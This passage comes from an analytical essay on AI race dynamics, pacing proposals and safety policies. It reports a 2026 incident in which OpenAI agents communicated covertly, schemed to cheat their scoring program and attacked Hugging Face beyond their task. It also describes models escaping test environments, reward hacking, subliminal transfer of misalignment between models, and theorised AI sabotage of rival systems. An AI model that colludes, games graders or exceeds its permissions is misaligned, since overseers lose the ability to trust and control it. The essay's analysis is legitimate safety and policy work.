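Companies also compete over release dates. In Qi's model, two companies are developing similar products. A product gets better and safer the longer its developer works on it, but whoever releases first gets the larger share of the market. Each company therefore wants to release just before the other, and both end up releasing earlier than they would like.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model closes 63% of the remaining gap to its best possible quality each year, and companies discount future profits by 10% a year. A company with no rival would release after 29 months. If it had a rival and the first to release got 55% of the market, it would release after 13 months. It would release after nine months if the first got 60%, and after about three if the first got 75%.

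Free models could speed up or delay other releases. If users can easily switch to a free alternative, the first company to release a model has less chance to lock them in, so it gains less by hurrying. But companies that know a rival is about to release a free model may rush to release their own first, as Meta may have done with Muse Spark Open. Closed releases create the same pressure. Qi notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks.

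Qi's model also suggests that the mandatory delays discussed in the last section could lead to worse models. Suppose each company has to submit a finished model and wait three months before releasing it, without changing it in the meantime. In the example where the first company gets 60% of the market, both would still release after about nine months, but they would submit their models after six. The released models would have 37% of their possible quality instead of 51%, and they would also be less safe. A minimum safety standard avoids this problem because a company can't meet it by submitting early. However, the result for delays assumes that work stops during the wait. A delay could make a model safer if the developer uses the time to test it and improve its safeguards.

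### Is it a race at all?

All these models assume that there is something to win. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people often infer this from the hurry among companies and countries, but that the hurry doesn't prove it, because many people may be building AI quickly even though it isn't in their own interest. She compares them to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers.

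The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. If going fast is a mistake even from a selfish point of view, rivals might stop once they understood this. Fudenberg and Koh's results partly support the view that racing can be against a company's own interest. In their model, companies can have a selfish reason to race, but not when the danger is high enough.

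But a race can be worth joining even if everyone who takes part expects to lose by it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show how. In a simple example, a company would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and its rivals' race already carries a 10% risk of one. If the company stays out, it expects to lose 10. If it joins, the risk rises to 12%, but it also gets a chance at a prize worth 8 on average, so it expects to lose only 4. Joining is the better choice even though the company has taken the danger into account, so explaining the danger to it wouldn't make it stop. It would still gain from an agreement that slowed everyone down, so Grace is right that a race is no reason to give up on coordination.

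In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a lead in AI is worth much less than politicians suppose. They see no finish line in AI like the one in the race to the Moon, and whatever the leader discovers also spreads to competitors. Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI said little about how it had made its reasoning model o1, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up its competitors too, instead of leaving them behind.

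Arbel and Tokson discuss two objections. The first is that some technologies, including stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, have stayed with their inventors for decades. They answer that those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, hosted access and researchers who change jobs. That answer is less convincing for frontier models, which also depend on enormous numbers of chips. The second objection is that an AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow such a system down long enough for others to catch up. If they are wrong, a lead of a few months could be very valuable, and leaks would matter only if they happened before the AI began improving itself.

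Even without self-improvement, leaks don't remove the reward for being first. Followers still need some months to catch up, and during that time the leader can charge more and win customers it may keep. Leaks shorten this lead. That makes it less valuable, as Arbel and Tokson say, but it also means that a company that depends on being ahead has to build its next model sooner.

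## Does a misaligned release put others off or spur them on?

A company that cuts corners to stay ahead is more likely to release, leak or lose control of a system that doesn't do what its makers intended. If the system causes visible harm, other developers may decide that such systems are too dangerous to build, or they may conclude that the first developer was careless and that they can do better.

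### Warning and demonstration

An accident can discourage other developers by making them worry about their own systems and by giving governments a reason to regulate the industry. But it also shows that the capability exists, since a weak system couldn't do much damage. Rivals may blame the developer instead of the technology, and anyone who fears an attack may want a powerful system for defence.

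Adding one term to the simple rule from the start shows how these effects combine. A developer now builds if

chance of success × value > cost + risk of an accident × loss from an accident

Suppose the developer that gave itself a 20% chance of success, with a value of 400 and a cost of 100, would lose another 300 if it had an accident of its own.

| What the developer believes | Chance × value | Cost + expected loss | Build? |
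|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone's accident | 20% × 400 = 80 | 100 + 2% × 300 = 106 | No |
| A rival's accident shows that the thing works, but the rival was careless | 30% × 400 = 120 | 100 + 2% × 300 = 106 | Yes |
| It shows that the thing works, and it could happen to us | 30% × 400 = 120 | 100 + 10% × 300 = 130 | No |
| It could happen to us, but we need the system for defence | 30% × 500 = 150 | 100 + 10% × 300 = 130 | Yes |

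In the third row, the warning deters the developer only because the developer expects to bear the loss itself. If the harm fell on other people and no law made the developer pay, the accident would be only a demonstration.

A warning may also need to be large to have any effect. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh, slowing down together is worthwhile only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 10% a year, so raising the estimate from 5% to 8% would change nothing. Faster safety research lowers this threshold. If it raised the companies' annual profit growth at the slower pace from 10% to 15%, the threshold would fall to 5%. An accident that leads to more safety research can make restraint more attractive, even if nobody changes their estimate of the danger. But this applies only when the companies are level. When one is behind, the cautious strategy in the model is for the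 leader to pause while the follower races to catch up.

Countries responded differently to the nuclear meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011. Germany quickly shut eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the rest. China suspended approvals for new reactors, but resumed them in October 2012 and went on to build more of them than any other country. The accident was only part of the reason for Germany's decision, since an earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power.

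### Can one model pass its flaws to another?

A misaligned system can also give other builders a flawed starting point. Anyone who fine-tunes downloaded weights begins with whatever tendencies the model already has. Distillation can pass on tendencies too, sometimes through data that looks harmless.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding any answer that wasn't just numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When they asked for a favourite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time and the fine-tuned copy more than 60%.

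The researchers then tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then had it write lists of numbers and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

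This can happen because the teacher and student start from the same weights. Training the teacher to favor owls changes many of its weights slightly, and some of those weights also affect how it continues a list of numbers. Training the student to write the same numbers tends to change those weights in the same direction.

Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically. Suppose the teacher's weights have changed by a small amount Δ, and a matrix J records how much each weight affects each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference gives

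student's change = η × JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, we multiply the two changes together, weight by weight, and add up the results. The total is η × |JΔ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the training examples are about. If the two models started from different weights, the same weight would do different jobs in each, and the proof would fail.

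The experiments are mostly consistent with this. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, except with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same weights. The student also didn't acquire the trait when the researchers put the number lists in its prompt instead of training it on them. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, but found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

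*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. If this is right, developers who retrain all of a model's weights have less to worry about. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. The paper focuses on open-weight models instead, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works.

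Hidden flaws therefore seem unlikely to carry over when a company such as Moonshot trains its own base model on Claude's answers. They are more likely to carry over when someone trains an open-weight model on text written by another version of the same model. But any model can learn flaws that are visible in the answers it is trained on. For example, distillers commonly keep the programs that pass their tests, so a program that passes by cheating would stay in the training data.

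### The attack on Hugging Face

The nearest real case is the escape of July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation.

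To test how well several models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. It unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

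According to OpenAI, the main model in the attack was an internal prototype that it never intended to release, so the attack gave rivals no new model to build on. It did show them what a large group of agents could do together, but some had already seen part of this for themselves. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had found their own models escaping from test environments. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

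These other incidents made it harder to blame OpenAI alone. They also suggest that developers can introduce the same flaw without copying each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model can earn rewards by cheating (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A rival that trains its models on similar tasks may get a similar result.

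Some evidence also points to the defensive motive. On 27 July, Nvidia announced a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and others to develop AI safety and security tools. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expected models would soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Demand for defensive tools gives developers another reason to keep improving their systems, although such tools don't have to be frontier models.

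### The calls for pacing

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 people. Nolan writes that the rogue agents prompted it. The attack probably helped to attract signatures, but the idea was older. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that Anthropic had called in June for AI companies to consider a coordinated pause. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 16 July, before the disclosure, that the heads of rival laboratories were also moving towards agreement on outside testing.

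The signatories' main worry was that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun human control. Their statement doesn't mention Hugging Face. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary. Many headlines overstated this as a call to slow down.

The attack had a clearer effect on OpenAI's Sam Altman. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On the day the statement came out, he said in an interview that the world might have to pace AI development while society prepared for the new capabilities.

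On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He feared that such a group could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

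Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

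President Trump rejected all this on 14 September, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The day before, he had said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". For Trump, the risk of losing to a rival mattered more than a warning about the technology.

Chinese officials and newspapers were suspicious for the opposite reason. Amodei's essay also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes a China Daily article that described the companies' support for pacing as a response to Chinese competition. A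 foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", KPBS reports in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Neither Chinese newspaper denied the danger, though. The Global Times argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, and China Daily wanted the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. The disagreement was mostly about who should make concessions. An accident may convince both sides of the danger without slowing either of them, if each thinks the other will use a slowdown to get ahead.

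### What the companies did

A company can support pacing and keep building at full speed, so pauses in training are better evidence than statements.

| Company | What it paused | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The attack, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities |
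| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of safety and security |

The first three pauses show that misaligned behaviour can slow development. Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement, but Altman had said before his interview of 28 July that the attack had already forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI and Anthropic were both responding to incidents involving their own models, though, so the pauses are weak evidence that one company's accident puts others off.

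The fourth pause might be better evidence, since it came months later. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He may have wanted to reassure investors, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The attack could also have influenced the decision indirectly, since he had cited it in September as a reason to slow down. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, which is a bigger commitment than signing a statement.

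New models kept coming out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the month after it reported concerns about the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major closed models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta since the start of the year, including 12 between 7 October and 18 November. Those 12 came out at a rate of about two a week, compared with 0.8 a week earlier in the year.

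Release dates are a poor measure of whether the warning worked, though they make it look like a failure. Anthropic gives June 2026 as Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff, so most of its training text probably dates from before the attack. A company that had already spent the money on a model had good reason to finish and sell it. The summer's pauses may also have delayed some releases until the autumn, making it look busier. If the attack discouraged companies from starting new models, the gap in releases would appear in 2027.

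The sequence also can't show what would have happened without the attack. Companies were already worried about AI that improves itself, and OpenAI had separate evidence about Astra. The attack may have made the pauses longer or easier to justify to customers and investors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, welcomed the pauses but wanted pacing to be predictable and verifiable instead of decided ad hoc by each company.

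### Would a misaligned system want competitors?

A sufficiently capable system might also affect what others build through its own actions. Theorists have suggested that it could help build successors, obstruct rival systems or try to prevent successors it can't control. All three ideas assume the system has goals that extend well beyond its current task.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that a system with almost any long-term goal has reason to protect that goal and acquire resources, because both make success more likely. A successor with the same goal would be useful to the system, while a rival with a different goal might compete for resources or shut it down. The system would therefore have a motive to sabotage a laboratory building such a rival.

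Sabotage would make sense only if the system expected a conflict and could act without exposing itself. A system trying to avoid shutdown might do better to stay unnoticed. It might also prefer to cooperate with other AI systems if they had similar goals or could help it.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated, sometimes at their own expense. One agent passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers". At least two different models took part, so different training didn't automatically make them rivals. But both models came from OpenAI, and many of the agents shared the goal of cheating the same scoring program. Helping another agent cheat is also very different from helping to build a more capable model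 that might replace the helper.

A misaligned AI might also hesitate, as people do, to build a more capable successor. If nobody knows how to give such a system the intended goals, the AI may not know either, and its successor could turn against it. The law professor Peter Salib made this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024).

This argument depends on whether the system could stop others from building a successor. Suppose it values a future at 1 if the most capable AI shares its goals and at 0 if not. If AI development stopped, it would keep some influence, worth 0.3. Building a successor with a 20% chance of sharing its goals is worth 0.2, so it would prefer that development stopped. But if people would otherwise build a successor with only a 5% chance of sharing its goals, it would do better to help and try to shape the result. It is more realistic to assume that others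 would keep building, since four companies released 44 models in under 11 months. A system could also copy itself. The copies would share its goals at first, so it wouldn't have to work out how to make a successor share them.

A misaligned system can influence its successors without escaping, because companies already use AI to build the next generation. A model could pass on a flaw by writing biased training data or approving bad work, even if it had no wish to reproduce itself and only tended to cheat for high scores.

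The Hugging Face investigation supports this last possibility more than long-term plotting. The agents mainly wanted to pass their tests, and Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. However, the investigators concentrated on a single week, and more capable systems might have longer-term aims. OpenAI later said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

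## Could a well-aligned system stop others from building dangerous ones?

The developer of a well-aligned system might use it to keep others from building dangerous ones, though the system would not obstruct rival projects for its own ends. The developer could share the system so that others had less need to build one, or hope that they would copy its safety measures. The developer could also use the system to protect people from other developers' mistakes, or to stop those developers by force. Nobody has shown that any AI system deterred anyone from building another. The evidence comes mostly from theory, nuclear history and what AI companies have done so far.

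### Sharing in exchange for restraint

People who can use a good system have less reason to build one, and a free model lowers the prices a new developer could charge. But Reflection AI and OpenAI both reacted to free Chinese models by producing open models of their own, because they didn't want the world to depend on China's. A well-aligned system also refuses dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, so much of the demand it leaves unmet is for dangerous systems.

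A developer might achieve more by sharing its knowledge with rivals on the condition that they don't build dangerous systems. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper from GovAI, works out when such a bargain would last. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

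In the model, two states do AI research, and one is ahead by a certain number of discoveries. Research costs money, may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. The states split the benefit of discoveries they both have, and the leader keeps the full benefit of those only it has. Any new discovery might also be a transformative AI, which would bring a permanent gain to the state that reaches it first and a permanent loss to the other.

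Under the bargain, the follower stops doing research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

Suppose the leader has 12 discoveries, the follower has ten of them, and each is worth 0.9 a year. They each earn 4.5 a year from the ten they share, and the leader earns another 1.8 from its extra two. If the leader makes a thirteenth discovery and hands over an older one as promised, it will earn 6.75 a year, compared with 7.2 if it keeps everything. Keeping its promise reduces the leader's earnings by 0.45 a year, but in return its rival neither races nor causes accidents.

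Whether both sides accept the bargain depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower has a good enough chance of overtaking that it prefers to race. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to share nothing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. High stakes make a bargain easier. When they cut the loser's yearly loss from 4 to 1, the leader would not share at any gap because it had too little to fear from a race.

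When ordinary discoveries are worth very little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up even without the bargain. When they are worth a great deal, the bargain fails however far behind the follower is. AI may be closer to the second case, since companies such as Moonshot can attract customers and investors with models months behind the frontier.

The bargain can hold even if one side can't check on the other. A follower that does secret research has to pay for it and risks an accident that would reveal it, while an honest follower gets discoveries for free. Cheating therefore isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is probably a long way off. If the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand over one discovery on a fixed schedule. But Stafford and Trager don't consider the case where neither side can check on the other, and some bargains that work with monitoring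 fail without it.

Sharing knowledge can also keep a rival from racing when paying it would not. If the leader pays its rival to stay out, the leader pulls further ahead until the rival can no longer threaten to race, and the leader can then stop paying. The rival foresees this and races while it still can. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough for its threat to remain credible. Hosted access is more like a payment because the leader can cut it off, which it can't do with published methods or weights.

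The best historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology with countries that gave up nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned of a vast increase in nuclear states within a decade. Today there are nine, although about 40 countries could build the weapons. Several countries were close enough to a bomb in the 1960s to worry the superpowers, but far enough away to find civilian help attractive. The treaty was not the only reason so few countries have the bomb, since some also relied on American protection. Studies suggest that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

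AI would be harder than nuclear technology to divide into a part to share and a part to give up. A power station and a bomb are different objects, but people can use the same model weights to find software flaws whether they want to fix them or exploit them. A leader could follow Stafford and Trager's scheme and share only older discoveries, but rivals have little reason to promise restraint in exchange for these when open-weight developers already give away models that are a few months behind the frontier.

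### The race to the top

Anthropic has long hoped to influence other developers by example. Amodei says it aims to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety too. He calls this a "race to the top".

Anthropic's safety policy is a good test because the company published it partly in the hope that others would copy it. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 listed capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the stronger safeguards Anthropic would need before going further with a model that had them. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed.

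Anthropic's example probably wasn't the only cause. METR had proposed the idea earlier in 2023, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write such policies. Four more joined later, but by the end of 2025 only 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

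Whether companies keep to their policies when doing so becomes difficult matters more than whether they publish them. Eight of the 12 policies set conditions under which the company would halt development. Two months after METR's count, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause. Williams and Freund were less troubled than some critics, because they had already thought a pause unlikely and a clause in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked them. But they worried that the companies that had copied Anthropic would now use its retreat as an excuse for their own. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

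Other companies had been loosening their promises too. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' safety policies and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By Zhu's strict standard, when companies announced the new versions, they left out or only partly described 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the improvements. The 75% may be somewhat too high, because Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others. A Claude AI model helped with the first round of classification, though Zhu checked many of its decisions.

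A company can weaken a promise without weakening its safety practices. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards when it dropped its promise to pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind had made some commitments weaker or vaguer. But it pointed out that unless a company explains its changes, outsiders can't tell whether it has lowered its standards or learned that the old ones were badly designed.

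On 12 September 2026, Amodei offered outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would "do the same", as *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) reports. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations 65 days later, but gave them much less access than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one critic said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

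Under the terms described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. But OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. METR can set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but insists they don't meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling an agreement with the White House and didn't mention the pledge, which makes it harder to credit Anthropic's example for the agreements.

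Rivals match capabilities at least as readily as they match safety measures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly equalled Mythos at hacking within weeks, though OpenAI was already developing it. Customers can see what a model does but not most of the work done to make it safe, so a rival that copies only the capabilities may lose few customers. A safe and profitable model also shows investors how much money another one could make.

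The best defence of leading by example is that a voluntary practice can become law and bind companies that would never have copied it. Anthropic credits policies like its own with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws mainly require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They may make new systems safer, but they aren't designed to reduce the number of systems. The practice also hasn't spread far in China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and uses the figure to argue for keeping China behind.

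### Finding flaws and secret projects

An aligned system could limit the damage from a dangerous one by finding security weaknesses first. With help from Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that a restricted system can protect people outside the company that made it. But fixing bugs doesn't stop anyone from building a system that is good at hacking, and at most makes such a system less useful.

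Protecting AI companies could do more to prevent copies, since anyone who steals a frontier model's weights immediately has an equivalent system. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged reliable protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". An AI system that found and fixed enough security flaws might change that. Rivals could still build similar systems by training on the outputs of hosted models, reading published research or working independently.

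AI might also help find secret projects. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and a system could search satellite images, power records and chip sales for signs of both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and help states make commitments they can't easily break. It also warns that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. A data centre serving customers looks the same from above as one training a new model. And because training costs fall every year, a project too large to hide today may be easy to hide in a few years.

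The other difficulty is trust, since Chinese officials would hardly accept an American system's judgement of activity in Chinese data centres. Each country could analyse the same evidence with its own system, or the two could build one together. In either case, AI could make an agreement easier to verify, which might make governments more willing to sign one, but they would still have to agree to inspections and let inspectors see the relevant records.

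A protective system can also alarm people who are left out of its protection. After Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

### Decisive advantage and pivotal acts

Some theorists have considered using a powerful system to forcibly prevent others from being built. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A project with such a lead could create a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. An effective singleton could stop everyone else from building dangerous systems.

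Bostrom thought the answer depended largely on how quickly AI improved after reaching human level. If it became vastly more capable within days or weeks, the first project to reach human level would probably have no close competitor by then. If the improvement took years, several projects would probably advance together.

Having a powerful technology first does not guarantee that a country can stop others from building it. For four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had shown that they worked. In 1946 it proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war. The American government did not make that threat, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A much more advanced AI might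 offer gentler ways to stop rivals, such as disabling computers without hurting anyone, which could make its owner more willing to act.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the first people to align a powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", one large enough to keep anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to illustrate how drastic the act would have to be. He was not proposing it as a plan.

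Yudkowsky also argued that this is so difficult because any system strong enough to perform the act would be strong enough to cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned. Its developers would have to get the alignment right the first time, rather than deal with the danger after building it, and they would have to work quickly because rivals would be close behind.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the plan itself in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argued that a laboratory that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them and their governments good reason to distrust it, which makes racing and conflict more likely well before it has a system that could do so. He thought a more promising approach was for AI developers to help the rest of society recognise and regulate the danger. In a later essay, he called this a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions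 contribute over time and no single group takes control.

People who share Yudkowsky's pessimism reply that institutions are too slow. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would lead governments to act, and it admits that this mostly didn't happen, which gives the reply some support. But the reply doesn't address Critch's main point, because a government that is slow to regulate AI in general might react very quickly to a company preparing to disable its computers.

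### The security dilemma

Critch's worry is an example of what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. When one state arms itself for protection, its rivals feel less safe and respond, which may leave everyone in more danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that the possibility of taking over the world with superintelligence could cause such a reaction, even if nobody ever built it.

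Nuclear weapons make the problem worse. Some analysts worry that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence almost perfect. The enemy could then no longer deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he expects states to find countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Others think spying would soon eliminate any advantage. Even if they are right, a government that fears losing its deterrent may be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis.

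Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, applies this to the large lead over China that Amodei wants America to keep. American officials may see such a lead as a safety margin, but Beijing could see it as a sign that it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

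Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 100, a world dominated by its rival at 20, and sabotaging the rival's AI project now, with the risk of war that brings, at 70. If it thinks the project has a 25% chance of giving the rival dominance, waiting is worth 80, so it waits. At 50%, waiting is worth only 60, so it sabotages the project. Good alignment could therefore make sabotage more likely, because a system that reliably does what its owner wants is more likely to give the owner dominance.

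Supporters of an American lead reply that China would try to build these systems whatever the United States did. That may be true eventually, but Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American plan to get there first might give China a reason to start. The Soviet bomb programme is a warning, since it was small until Stalin saw at Hiroshima what a rival could do.

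### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal tries to use this fear to create stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominance through AI. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage it. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

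A state could begin by spying on a rival's project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. To keep this from turning into a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended that states make clear what they would respond to and build data centres far from cities. None of this requires a well-aligned AI, although a system that was good at hacking would help both attackers and defenders.

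The threat works only if a state recognises a dangerous project in time, which is difficult if training a more capable model looks like ordinary commercial work. The threat also has to be severe enough, and losing a project to sabotage is much less severe than the destruction of a country, which nuclear retaliation could cause. If a project costs 100 and is worth 1,000 if it succeeds, it is worth attempting even when rivals have an 80% chance of stopping it, because the remaining 20% is worth 200. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to deter this project. Threatening wider retaliation would deter more strongly but also raise the risk of war.

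Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage can both delay a project and strengthen the desire for it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme. By 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

### Is a lead of months enough?

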